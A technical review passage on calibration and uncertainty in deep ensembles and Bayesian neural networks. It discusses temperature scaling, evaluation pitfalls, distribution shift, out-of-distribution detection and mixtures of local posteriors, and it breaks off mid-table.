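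Now suppose that both classifiers are calibrated. Each always assigns a probability of 0.8 to its chosen class and is right 80% of the time, the two classes are equally common, and the classifiers use independent evidence. They are both right on 64% of inputs and both wrong on 4%. When they agree, their average probability for the chosen class is 0.8, but that choice is right 64/68 = 94% of the time. When they disagree, the average is 0.5 for each class, which is correct. The averaged prediction therefore has an ECE of 0.68 × 0.14 = 0.096, although each classifier has an ECE of zero.

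The average is too low because agreement between independent sources is additional evidence. Each classifier gives odds of 4 to 1, and independent odds multiply, so the correct odds are 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94. Multiplying the odds is the same as adding the logits. *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (2022) proves that, under assumptions that include calibrated models and equally common classes, no other way of combining two models has a lower classification error than adding their logits.

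Ensemble members fall well short of this extreme because their evidence is not independent. They learn from the same training data, so the same unusual photograph tends to mislead several of them. If two calibrated classifiers with a confidence of 0.8 disagree on a share d of inputs, their accuracy where they agree is

$$\frac{0.8 - d/2}{1 - d}$$

If the networks' errors are independent, d = 0.32 and the accuracy is 94%. At d = 0.10 the accuracy falls to 83%. At d = 0 it is 80%, so the average is calibrated again. Fort and colleagues found that separately trained networks disagree less often than networks with independent errors would.

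Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, derive a general formula for two classes. Let y be 1 if class 1 is correct and 0 otherwise, and let p be the probability that a classifier gives to class 1. Their score compares the actual squared error with the squared error that the probabilities imply:

$$\text{DC}(p) = \mathbb{E}\left[(y-p)^2 - p(1-p)\right]$$

The score is positive for an overconfident classifier, negative for an underconfident one and zero for a calibrated one. (It can also be zero if errors in both directions cancel.) For an equal average of M classifiers,

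$$\text{DC}(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\text{DC}(p_m) \;-\; 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(p_m-\bar p)^2\right]$$

The last term is twice the variance among the members. In the first example, each classifier scores 0.08 and the variance term is also 0.08, so the average scores zero. In the second, the classifiers score zero and the average scores −0.058. So if the members are calibrated but differ at all, their average must be underconfident.

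*Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (Wu and Gales, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion for more than two classes. Suppose that every member's average confidence equals its accuracy. The ensemble's average confidence cannot exceed the members' average confidence, so it cannot exceed their average accuracy. The ensemble can therefore be calibrated in this sense only if it is no more accurate than its members are on average. Ensembles usually are more accurate, so calibrating the members tends to leave the ensemble underconfident.

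### Averages over posterior draws

The formula holds wherever the probabilities come from, so it also applies to draws from a posterior. It implies that if a Bayesian average is calibrated, the individual draws must be overconfident unless they all agree. The HMC draws on CIFAR-10 fit this pattern, since some were badly overconfident while their average was slightly underconfident.

Averaging can therefore help or hurt a local approximation. It greatly improved IVON's calibration on CIFAR-100, as described earlier, because the network at the mean was far too confident. Rahaman and Thiery found the opposite with networks trained using mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels. An image that is 70% cat and 30% dog gets the label (0.7, 0.3), so the network learns to be less confident. They compared the ECE of 20 individual networks with that of their average:

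| Data | Method | Individual networks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SWAG | 0.032 | 0.044 |
| CIFAR-10 | MC dropout | 0.066 | 0.076 |
| CIFAR-100 | SWAG | 0.033 | 0.055 |
| CIFAR-100 | MC dropout | 0.049 | 0.091 |

The same problem can arise when someone fits several local posteriors and averages their predictions. If they tune each posterior's Gaussian width or dropout rate so that its own predictions are calibrated, the average will tend to be underconfident. It is safer to choose these settings by checking the calibration of the final average.

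### Temperature scaling before or after averaging

In the example with independent evidence, a single temperature calibrates the averaged probabilities. A temperature of 0.5 squares them and rescales them to sum to one, which turns 0.8 into 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94 and leaves 0.5 unchanged. Scaling the two classifiers separately would change nothing, because both are already calibrated and would get a temperature of 1.

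Rahaman and Thiery compared the options with ResNets trained on all of CIFAR-100, without mixup:

| Prediction | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, unscaled | 70.8% | 0.098 | 1.17 |
| Single network, scaled | 70.8% | 0.021 | 1.07 |
| Ensemble of unscaled networks | 78.4% | 0.059 | 0.782 |
| Ensemble of separately scaled networks | 78.4% | 0.132 | 0.859 |
| Ensemble, scaled after averaging | 78.4% | 0.034 | 0.770 |

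Applying temperature scaling to each network separately made the networks much better calibrated but more than doubled the ECE of their ensemble. Scaling after averaging gave the ensemble its best ECE and NLL. In all of Rahaman and Thiery's experiments, the best temperature for the averaged predictions was below 1, which means they were underconfident before scaling.

The effect was larger with little data and strong augmentation. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with mixup, one network had an ECE of 0.073, an ensemble of four had 0.124 and an ensemble of 15 had 0.139. The Brier score improved with each increase in size, so the larger ensembles predicted better despite being worse calibrated. Scaling after averaging lowered the ECE of the 15-member ensemble to 0.032.

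Whether the temperature is applied before or after averaging matters less than which prediction it is chosen to improve. Rahaman and Thiery also tried applying one shared temperature to every member before averaging, but chose it to minimise the loss of the averaged prediction. This worked about as well as scaling afterwards and left the individual networks slightly overconfident, as the formula implies. Fredsgaard and Schmidt also found almost no difference between these two methods. In practice, the methods differ only in that scaling before averaging occasionally changes the predicted class, which scaling afterwards never does.

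Wu and Gales found smaller effects with ensembles of four architectures on CIFAR-100. For a wide ResNet, the ECE was 0.032 without scaling, 0.019 with a separate temperature for each member and 0.018 with one temperature after averaging. Using six temperatures, one for each range of the ensemble's confidence, lowered the ECE to 0.012 but improved the NLL by only 0.002. They chose the temperature to minimise ECE, not NLL, and for one of the DenseNets, scaling after averaging lowered the ECE from 0.025 to 0.018 but raised the NLL from 0.670 to 0.685.

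### Tuning the members for the ensemble

Fredsgaard and Schmidt tested the same idea on four kinds of data in their comparison of joint and individual tuning. The table shows the ensembles' ECE with 5% of the training data used as a shared validation set and each temperature chosen to minimise the NLL.

| Task | Members | No scaling | Each member scaled | One joint temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
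| CIFAR-10 photographs | 4 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.005 |
| Chemical compounds | 4 | 0.028 | 0.048 | 0.039 |
| Forest cover types | 8 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| News articles | 8 | 0.021 | 0.042 | 0.021 |

Joint scaling was at least as good as individual scaling on every task. But it was clearly better than no scaling only for the photographs, and it made calibration worse for the chemical compounds. That dataset has 3,288 training examples, so the temperature depended on only about 164 of them. The NLL changed by no more than 0.007 on any task. These gains are much smaller than Rahaman and Thiery's, probably because the unscaled ensembles were already well calibrated.

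The size of the validation set mattered too. With only 50 validation images on CIFAR-10, joint scaling raised the average NLL from 0.129 to 0.544, with large differences between runs. Setting aside 20% of the training data avoided this problem, but the ensemble's error rose from 4.1% to 4.7% because its members trained on less data. Fredsgaard and Schmidt generally got the best results by setting aside 1% to 5%.

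Tuning the weight decay jointly usually led to a slightly weaker penalty. On CIFAR-10, the best value was 0.00075 for a single network and 0.00056 for the ensemble. The weaker penalty raised the members' average ECE from 0.012 to 0.013 but lowered the ensemble's from 0.009 to 0.006. On the chemical compounds, joint tuning reduced the error from 19.2% to 18.5% without changing the ECE. On forest cover, it reduced the error from 3.31% to 3.16%, but the ECE rose from 0.001 to 0.004. Both procedures gave the same value for news articles.

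Joint early stopping, which ends training when the ensemble's validation loss stops improving rather than each member's, led to longer training and lowered the ensemble's error and NLL. It usually made the individual members' calibration worse. Temperature scaling added no significant benefit to these ensembles, so it may be unnecessary with joint early stopping. Fredsgaard and Schmidt did not test Bayesian networks, but those also average their predictions, so the same arithmetic is a reason to tune them on the average.

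### Problems with the usual measures

In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) argue that many published comparisons use measures that cannot rank methods reliably. They trained several image classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and compared deep ensembles with eight other ways of averaging predictions.

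The expected calibration error (ECE) is a biased estimate of the true calibration error. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier makes 100 predictions in a bin with a confidence of 0.8. By chance, the share of correct predictions varies with a standard deviation of 0.04, so the expected gap in that bin is about 0.03 instead of zero. Narrower bins hold fewer predictions, so chance produces larger gaps in them. The bias also differs between models, because their confidences fall into different bins. A refined version of the ECE puts equal numbers of predictions in each bin and covers all the classes, but it did not solve the problem. On CIFAR-100, its ranking of methods changed with the number of bins and with the threshold for ignoring small probabilities.

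The log-likelihood is flawed in a different way because it depends strongly on the temperature that training happens to produce, which a user can correct in seconds. Ashukha and colleagues therefore compare methods by their log-likelihood after temperature scaling. To avoid holding out training data, they split the test set in half, fit the temperature on one half and evaluate on the other, then swap the halves. They repeat this for five random splits and average the results.

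Temperature scaling can reverse the ranking of two methods. In one ImageNet experiment, each member of an ensemble classified its own randomly cropped and flipped copy of the image, a practice known as test-time augmentation. This improved accuracy but worsened the raw log-likelihood. After temperature scaling, the ensemble with augmentation had the better log-likelihood, so its lower raw score was due entirely to its temperature.

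Ashukha and colleagues also criticise the curves Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used in 2017, which show accuracy on all predictions above a confidence threshold. A less confident model has fewer predictions above each threshold, so the curves compare accuracy on different inputs. Discarding the same share of predictions from each model would be fairer. Part of the ensembles' advantage in that experiment may therefore come from lower confidence rather than from being better at recognising doubtful inputs.

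AUROC has a similar problem when it is used to measure how well uncertainty identifies a model's own mistakes. Each model makes different mistakes, so the detection task differs between models. Out-of-distribution detection does not have this problem, because every model has to separate the same two groups of inputs.

### What remains of the ensemble's advantage

Tuning the temperature for each method removes much of the apparent benefit of the simplest Bayesian approximations. Ashukha and colleagues found that a single temperature-scaled network usually matched MC dropout, variational inference and a Laplace approximation on CIFAR, except with one older architecture, VGG. SWAG kept a clear advantage over those three methods. Deep ensembles did best when all methods averaged the same number of predictions, and methods that averaged dozens of networks often only matched an ensemble of a few.

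The study is weaker evidence against variational inference than against the other methods. To prevent underfitting on CIFAR, the researchers multiplied most of the penalty for moving away from the prior by 0.0001 or less, so the training objective was far from a standard ELBO. The comparison also predates the variational method IVON.

The ensemble's large advantage over one temperature-scaled network comes mainly from accuracy rather than calibration. In Rahaman and Thiery's CIFAR-100 results, scaling a single network lowered its NLL from 1.17 to 1.07, while the scaled ensemble reached 0.770, so scaling alone accounted for about a quarter of the total reduction. The scaled single network had a lower ECE than the ensemble, 0.021 against 0.034, but its accuracy was 70.8%, against the ensemble's 78.4%. Ashukha and colleagues also found that accuracy and log-likelihood were closely related across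 the methods they tested, with a correlation above 0.95 after temperature scaling.

Ashukha and colleagues found that on ImageNet, a single network with test-time augmentation came close to a plain deep ensemble that averaged the same number of predictions, and it takes less compute to train. The ensemble also improved with augmentation. Augmentation helped less on CIFAR, where the images are so small that crops differ little.

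### A comparison on heartbeat recordings

Most of this evidence comes from benchmark photographs. *A Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification Techniques in Deep Learning* (Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods on photoplethysmography, which measures the pulse by shining light into the skin. The classifiers had to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in 25-second recordings from a wrist-worn device. The training set had about 106,000 recordings from 88 people. The test set had 15,377 recordings from 24 people, none of whom contributed to any other part of the data.

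The study compared a single MAP network, an ensemble of five networks, and MC dropout with 50 passes. It also recalibrated the ensemble and MC dropout with temperature scaling or isotonic regression, which fits a flexible rising step function instead of a single temperature. The table lists results for an AlexNet first, then a larger ResNet. AUROC measures how well the predictions separate recordings with and without fibrillation.

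| Method | ECE | NLL | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.122 / 0.098 | 1.153 / 1.169 | 0.81 / 0.84 |
| MC dropout | 0.071 / 0.087 | 0.880 / 1.053 | 0.82 / 0.85 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.076 / 0.074 | 0.927 / 0.973 | 0.83 / 0.86 |
| MC dropout, temperature scaling | 0.068 / 0.078 | 0.749 / 0.691 | 0.82 / 0.85 |
| Ensemble, temperature scaling | 0.081 / 0.075 | 0.734 / 0.692 | 0.83 / 0.86 |
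| MC dropout, isotonic regression | 0.048 / 0.055 | 0.734 / 0.712 | 0.82 / 0.85 |
| Ensemble, isotonic regression | 0.062 / 0.050 | 0.705 / 0.682 | 0.83 / 0.85 |

MC dropout and the ensemble both improved on the single network, but neither was clearly better. Before recalibration, MC dropout had the lower NLL with the AlexNet and the ensemble with the ResNet. After temperature scaling, their NLLs differed by at most 0.015. Recalibration lowered the NLL more than switching methods did. Bench and colleagues conclude that their results do not support the expected advantage of ensembles, although they note that a higher dropout rate might have made the difference between the methods larger.

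The study did not apply temperature scaling to the single network, so it cannot show how much averaging helps once every method has its best temperature. The test set also provides less evidence than its size suggests, because recordings from the same person resemble each other and only five of the 24 people had no fibrillation. Differences of 0.005 in ECE between methods could easily be due to chance.

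Bench and colleagues also calculated the ECE separately for recordings with and without fibrillation. For the ResNet ensemble it was 0.186 with fibrillation and 0.013 without. Temperature scaling changed these to 0.083 and 0.127, and the researchers take such results as a sign that overall calibration hides poor reliability within each class. The ensemble did miss many cases, with an accuracy of 61% on recordings with fibrillation and 88% on the rest. But an ECE calculated this way is hard to interpret, because even a perfectly calibrated classifier can have a high ECE within each class. Suppose 30 of 100 similar recordings show fibrillation, and the classifier gives each of the 100 a probability of 0.7 of being normal. It is calibrated on the whole group, but it is right on all 70 normal recordings and wrong on the other 30, so its ECE is 0.3 on the normal recordings and 0.7 on those with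 fibrillation. Grouping recordings by something known before the diagnosis, such as the patient's age or the quality of the signal, would avoid this problem.

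## Shifted data and unfamiliar inputs

A deployed classifier receives two kinds of input that its training data did not cover. Shifted inputs show a known class under new conditions, such as a blurred photograph of a cat or a wildlife photograph from a new camera. Unfamiliar inputs belong to none of the training classes, such as an image of a house number given to a network trained only on animals and vehicles.

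A good model still classifies shifted inputs, but its confidence falls as much as its accuracy. If blur cuts accuracy from 95% to 70%, average confidence should drop to about 70%. An input from an unknown class should get a high uncertainty score, so that the surrounding system can reject it or pass it to a person. The system shouldn't reject every unusual input, because some, such as a slightly noisy image of a cat, are still easy to recognise.

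### Calibration on corrupted inputs

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran an early large comparison of methods under distribution shift in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They rotated and displaced MNIST digits, and they applied the corruption types from CIFAR-10-C to the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, producing 80 corrupted versions of each. They also tested a text classifier on newsgroup posts and an advertising model trained on 37 million examples. For the advertising model, they simulated shift by replacing categories with random ones.

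The methods were a single network, the same network with temperature scaling, MC dropout, mean-field variational inference, dropout and variational inference applied only to the last layer, and an ensemble of ten networks. The table gives the ECE over the corrupted test sets.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
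| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| MC dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 0.064 | 0.187 | not run | not run |
| Last-layer variational inference | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Every method got worse as the corruption grew stronger. On CIFAR-10, MC dropout and temperature scaling were close to the ensemble at the median, but the ensemble did better on the harder test sets. Temperature scaling fits its one constant to clean validation images, and corruption makes the network more overconfident than that constant can correct. On the advertising data, temperature scaling made calibration worse, raising the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113.

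The ensemble also had the highest accuracy on corrupted photographs and the best Brier scores. On ImageNet, MC dropout's median ECE was less than half that of the single network, but its median Brier score was worse (0.754 against 0.733, omitting the factor 1/K), so the ECE alone would be misleading here. Five members were enough to get most of the ensemble's benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single network provided none of that benefit.

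The ranking did not hold in every test. On MNIST, mean-field inference had the lowest accuracy on clean digits but the best Brier score under strong shift. On the advertising data, MC dropout overtook the ensemble in Brier score once more than 60% of the categories were random. Ovadia and colleagues could not get mean-field inference to work well on ImageNet or with their text network, so the comparison provides little evidence about how it performs at scale.

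A more serious objection is that each Bayesian method in the comparison modeled the weights around a single solution, while the ensemble combined ten training runs. The ensemble may therefore have done better because it covered more modes, and a Bayesian method that explored the posterior more fully might have matched it.

### Why accurate averaging can fail on corrupted images

HMC explores the posterior far more fully than any of those methods, but Izmailov and colleagues found that it generalised poorly under shift. HMC was more than five points more accurate than a single MAP network on clean CIFAR-10 images, but on the most strongly pixelated images its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the MAP network. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) traced the problem to weights that the training data do not constrain.

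MNIST digits have black borders, so some pixels are zero in every training image. Let x_d be such a dead pixel and w_d the weight that connects it to a hidden unit. The unit receives

$$u = w_d x_d + \sum_{i \neq d} w_i x_i + b$$

During training x_d = 0, so w_d has no effect on any prediction and drops out of the likelihood. If the prior treats w_d as independent of the other weights, written w₋d, the posterior splits into two factors:

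$$p(w \mid D) \;\propto\; \bigl[\,p(D \mid w_{-d})\, p(w_{-d})\,\bigr]\; p(w_d)$$

The posterior of w_d therefore equals its prior, however many images the training set contains. A Bayesian network samples this weight at random from that prior. In MAP training, only weight decay acts on the weight, so each gradient step multiplies it by 1 − αλ, where α is the learning rate. With αλ = 0.001, 5,000 steps shrink the weight to 0.7% of its starting value.

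Suppose noise in a test image sets the dead pixel to 2, while the other pixels and the bias contribute 1 to a ReLU unit. The MAP network has w_d ≈ 0, so the unit still outputs 1. With a prior standard deviation of 1, three posterior draws might have w_d = −1.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The unit then receives −2, 2 and 4, and outputs 0, 2 and 4. Its average output over the whole prior is 1.40, or 4.51 if the pixel is set to 10. The random contributions do not cancel, because the ReLU outputs 0 whenever its total input is negative. In Bayesian linear regression they would cancel in the mean prediction, and only the uncertainty would grow.

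An image has many such pixels and a layer has many units, so later layers receive values that no training image produced. Izmailov and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, as the pixel's value grows, the class a draw predicts eventually depends only on its random weights and no longer on the image.

Dead pixels are a special case of a problem that arises whenever all training inputs satisfy a linear relation. For example, if two neighbouring pixels are always equal in training, the data constrain the sum of their weights, but the difference keeps its prior distribution. When noise makes the pixels differ, this random difference affects the network's output. A convolutional network applies each filter across the whole image, so the problem arises there when a relation holds within every small patch. Noise breaks such relations but moving the whole digit preserves them, and Bayesian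 convolutional networks coped well with displaced digits.

The table shows accuracy for a fully connected network on MNIST.

| Method | Clean | Gaussian noise | Changed scale | Brightness | Stripe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single MAP network | 98.5% | 70.6% | 77.6% | 50.6% | 34.1% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 97.9% | 62.5% | 70.5% | 68.9% | 47.7% |
| HMC | 98.2% | 43.2% | 69.5% | 22.3% | 34.8% |

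Mean-field inference avoids much of the problem because its independent Gaussians cannot leave one combination of weights free while fixing other combinations of the same weights, so it usually narrows the distribution of every weight involved. The exception is the dead pixel, where one weight is free by itself and the mean-field fit copies the prior. Deep ensembles avoid the problem because each member is approximately a MAP solution. SWAG and MC dropout benefit similarly. The iterates that SWAG collects late in training have weights near zero in the unused directions, and MC dropout builds its draws from a network trained with weight decay.

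The same mechanism hurts Bayesian networks when data are scarce. With 50 training digits, HMC reached 53.4% accuracy and MAP reached 66.4%. With 1,000 digits they were nearly equal, at 90.3% and 90.2%. The experiments used small networks and a single HMC chain of 100 draws each, but the large ResNet-20 experiment showed similar weaknesses to noise and blur.

### Priors for the unused directions

If the prior causes the trouble, a different prior should reduce it. Izmailov and colleagues first tried the obvious alternatives. Heavier-tailed priors did not solve the problem, and a cold posterior helped against some kinds of noise but made brightness and stripes worse on MNIST. They then designed a prior for the first layer that follows the training inputs:

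$$p(w^{(1)}) = \mathcal{N}(0,\; \alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I)$$

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, α now sets the overall scale, and ε is a small constant. Along any direction, the prior variance is α times the variance of the data, plus ε. A dead pixel has no variance, so its weight gets a prior variance of ε. With ε = 0.0001, the weight's prior standard deviation is 0.01, so a pixel value of 2 typically shifts the unit by 0.02 instead of 2. The prior, called EmpCov, uses the training images but not their labels. For convolutional layers, Σ describes patches instead of whole images.

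With EmpCov, HMC became competitive with a deep ensemble of ten networks on CIFAR-10 and, in a fully connected network, on MNIST. For a convolutional network on MNIST, accuracy rose from 32.7% to 58.3% under Gaussian noise and from 90.7% to 96.5% under impulse noise. Accuracy under brightness and fog hardly improved, because these corruptions shift the average pixel value. Adding a constant c to every pixel changes a filter's output by c times the sum of its weights. The brightness corruption shifts pixels by 1.44 standard deviations. If a filter's weights sum to −1.5, this shift lowers its output by 2.2 everywhere, and the ReLU may then set it to zero.

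A second prior, SumFilter, favours filters whose weights sum to nearly zero. It greatly improved accuracy under brightness and fog but not under Gaussian noise. Each prior therefore helps with the kind of corruption it was designed for, but neither helps with every kind. On CIFAR-10, HMC with EmpCov still did worse than MAP when the contrast changed.

EmpCov also failed to help in a test where ten pixels revealed the class of every training digit but not of the test digits. A convolutional network reached 48.6% accuracy with MAP training, 64.3% with HMC and the standard prior, 64.4% with HMC and EmpCov, and 73.0% as a deep ensemble. The ten pixels vary a lot in the training data, so EmpCov gives their weights a wide prior. HMC beat the single MAP network here, so accurate posterior averaging does worse than MAP training under only some kinds of shift.

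### Shift in medical images

Artificial corruptions are easy to produce but may not resemble the changes in data that occur after a model is deployed. In *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, Band, Rudner and colleagues (2021) built two tests from retinal photographs. Diabetic retinopathy can cause blindness, and the classifier must predict whether a case is at least moderate, the level at which a patient should see an ophthalmologist.

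In the country-shift task, networks train on 35,126 images from the EyePACS dataset, 19.6% of them positive. The shifted test set has 2,929 images from India, with different patients, different equipment and more visual noise. In the severity-shift task, the researchers remove all severe and proliferative cases from the training set, which leaves 33,545 images, and test on 3,524 of these cases. These cases are all positive, so accuracy on them only measures how many the model misses. A model that flagged every eye would score 100%, so the ordinary test set of 40,727 images is also needed.

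The benchmark compares single models with single models and ensembles with ensembles, including ensembles of Bayesian networks. This answers the objection that a plain ensemble could score better in the 2019 comparison merely by combining more training runs.

Band and colleagues also test whether the uncertainty is useful to a clinic. The most uncertain images go to an expert, and the researchers measure the model's performance on the rest at every referral rate. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 images correctly and 20 are referred. If those 20 are the model's mistakes, its accuracy on the rest is 100%. Random referral leaves it at 80% on average, and referring 20 correct cases lowers it to 75%. They rank images by total uncertainty rather than only the epistemic part, because a blurred image can cause a mistake as easily as an unfamiliar one.

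### A wider test of realistic shift

Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, covered more kinds of data with six datasets from WILDS, a collection of real distribution shifts. Five are classification tasks:

- animals in photographs from new camera traps (182 species)
- land use in satellite images from other years (62 classes)
- genetic treatments of cells in new experimental batches (1,139 classes)
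- toxic comments, scored on the demographic group where the model does worst
- star ratings in product reviews by new reviewers

In all five, training started from a pretrained network. On the camera-trap photographs, the ensemble was clearly the best calibrated. Macro F1 gives rare species the same weight as common ones, and higher is better.

| Method | Macro F1 | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
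| Single network | 0.280 | 70.8% | 0.140 | 1.51 |
| MC dropout | 0.274 | 71.0% | 0.138 | 1.46 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.270 | 69.4% | 0.053 | 1.57 |
| Last-layer mean-field | 0.282 | 71.8% | 0.097 | 1.54 |
| SWAG | 0.302 | 73.3% | 0.117 | 1.32 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 0.312 | 75.2% | 0.019 | 1.07 |

SWAG's macro F1 (0.302 ± 0.009) was close to the ensemble's (0.312 ± 0.007). The ensemble's margin of error is probably too small, because any two of the three ensembles shared four of their five members. Seligmann and colleagues trained six networks and left out a different one for each ensemble.

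On both text tasks, the most accurate methods were local variational approximations, including Blundell and colleagues' mean-field method applied only to the last layer, and ensembles brought no benefit. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the ensemble members end in the same mode because they all start from the same pretrained weights. This can only be part of the explanation, because their image ensembles helped a great deal even though those members also started from shared pretrained weights, apart from a new last layer. Both text tasks used one architecture, DistilBERT, so the failure of ensembles may not extend to other language models.

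Local approximations sometimes failed severely. Last-layer Laplace had an accuracy of 21.7% on the worst region of the satellite images, with an average confidence of about 0.80. Using 1,000 draws raised accuracy only to 24.3%, so too few draws cannot be the main cause. Most variational methods were much less accurate than a single network on the cell images. The study's version of IVON also did poorly on CIFAR-10, with 84.2% accuracy, but it predates the one Shen and colleagues tested.

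Seligmann and colleagues also trained ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on corrupted images. They report a signed calibration error, which is accuracy minus confidence, so subtracting it from accuracy gives the average confidence. The last three columns show results for the strongest corruption.

| Method | Accuracy, clean | Confidence, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | Confidence, corrupted | NLL, corrupted |
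|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 92.5% | 0.970 | 68.9% | 0.906 | 1.49 |
| MC dropout | 92.7% | 0.920 | 62.9% | 0.770 | 1.31 |
| Mean-field | 89.8% | 0.944 | 58.4% | 0.852 | 2.41 |
| SWAG | 92.1% | 0.879 | 69.6% | 0.708 | 0.93 |
| Deep ensemble | 94.4% | 0.941 | 73.3% | 0.808 | 0.94 |

On the corrupted images, the single network lost 24 points of accuracy, but its confidence fell by only six. The ensemble lost 21 points and its confidence fell by 13, so it was still overconfident, but less so. SWAG's confidence almost matched its accuracy, and its NLL equalled the ensemble's within the margin of error. However, SWAG's confidence was already four points too low on clean images, which explains part of its good calibration under corruption. A user who expects strong shift might accept underconfidence on clean images in return for this calibration, but the calibration does not mean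 that SWAG recognises corrupted images better.

### Disagreement on unknown classes

Researchers hope that networks which agree on familiar inputs will disagree on inputs from unknown classes. Ovadia and colleagues trained networks on DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria, then added 60 other classes to the test set. Ensembles did best, but fewer than 65% of their predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9 were correct, because they gave many of the unknown bacteria a confident label.

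Recent results mostly support using disagreement. *probly* (2026) reports that deep ensembles clearly beat a single model at detecting images far from the training data, such as close-ups of textures. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) compared three measures of epistemic uncertainty for ensembles, MC dropout and Laplace approximations trained on CIFAR-10. The entropy difference, also called mutual information, separated familiar from unfamiliar images best, though the ranking can depend on the kind of shift.

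Mutual information can be only modestly better than plain confidence at detecting unfamiliar inputs. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) used a five-member ensemble trained on records of intensive-care patients to detect records of newborns. The AUROC was 0.701 with the ensemble's confidence as the score, 0.752 with mutual information, and 0.753 with a new score that sums separate contributions from each class. The experiment used a single ensemble, so the 0.001 difference between the last two scores is not meaningful.

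Disagreement between ensemble members also detects unfamiliar inputs better for neural networks than for some other models. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025), epistemic uncertainty was clearly the best detector on every dataset for ensembles of neural networks, but not always for ensembles of decision trees. The paper tentatively suggests that a neural network extends its decision boundary into regions without data and makes confident predictions there, so its aleatoric uncertainty stays low. Under this explanation, an unfamiliar input to a tree tends to land in a leaf that mixes several classes, which raises aleatoric uncertainty too.

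Networks can disagree in their logits but give nearly the same class probabilities. Suppose that, for the same input, one network outputs logits of (10, 0) and another outputs (20, 0). Both give the first class a probability of almost exactly 1, so the mutual information is close to zero, although the largest logits differ by 10. *Logit Disagreement* (2025) proposes scores based on how much the largest logit varies across posterior draws, which would detect this difference.

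The uncertainty scores from deep ensembles and Bayesian neural networks do not compare an input with the training data. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that stand in for engineering simulations, points out that an ensemble detects unfamiliar inputs only if its members happen to respond differently to them, which users have to check by experiment. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that epistemic uncertainty concerns which label is right, not whether the input belongs to any known class. For example, a classifier of cats and dogs may learn from so many photographs that all its plausible versions call a fox a dog. Epistemic uncertainty is then low, even though the fox is still unfamiliar. The paper argues that more training data therefore makes epistemic uncertainty less useful for detecting unfamiliar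 inputs, because the posterior collapses towards a single function.

The dead pixel is an exception to that argument. Its weight keeps its prior distribution however many digits the network is trained on, so exact posterior draws would still give different predictions for images that light up the border. Members of an ensemble trained with weight decay would all give the pixel almost no weight, so their predictions would agree. The randomness that damages HMC's predictions on noisy digits could therefore help it detect new kinds of input. HMC's lead over the ensemble in detecting house numbers is consistent with this.

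## Combining an ensemble with a posterior around each member

A deep ensemble covers several modes but represents each one by a single point. A local approximation describes the weights around a solution but covers only that one. A Bayesian deep ensemble combines the two: the user trains K networks, fits an approximate posterior q_k around each, and averages the predictions of draws from all of them. The approximation to the full posterior is then a mixture,

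$$q(w) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, q_k(w), \qquad \text{usually with } \pi_k = \tfrac{1}{K}$$

If each q_k is a Gaussian with mean m_k and covariance λΣ_k, its draws converge to m_k as λ shrinks to zero, leaving a plain ensemble of the networks m_k. With a Laplace approximation, m_k is the trained network, so the limit is the original deep ensemble. With SWAG, m_k is the average of weight snapshots taken along the training path, so the limit is an ensemble of weight-averaged networks, which may predict better or worse than the originals.

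Wilson and Izmailov introduced the SWAG version, MultiSWAG, in 2020. Eschenhagen and colleagues followed in 2021 with mixtures of Laplace approximations. Local approximations usually improve a single network, and ensembles improve it more, so using both seemed likely to bring a further gain.

### Gaussians around as many as 20 members

Jordahn and colleagues tested that expectation on a larger scale. They trained each model 30 times from different random starts and fitted three posterior approximations around every solution: SWAG, last-layer Laplace, and last-layer Laplace refined by a normalising flow. A normalising flow is a series of invertible transformations that turns a Gaussian into a more flexible distribution, here trained to increase the ELBO. All three methods start from a trained network, so the Bayesian ensembles use the same training runs as the plain ensemble and differ only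 in adding an approximation around each solution.

They used two wide residual networks on CIFAR-10, the smaller of the two on CIFAR-100, and a small transformer trained from scratch on SST-2 film reviews. For each ensemble size, they drew 30 random combinations from the pool of 30 networks. The table shows the test log-likelihood, where higher is better.

| Data | Method | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 20 |
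|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, smaller network | Plain | −0.222 | −0.175 | −0.151 | −0.143 | −0.139 |
| | SWAG | −0.180 | −0.160 | −0.149 | −0.145 | −0.143 |
| | Laplace | −0.208 | −0.171 | −0.154 | −0.149 | −0.146 |
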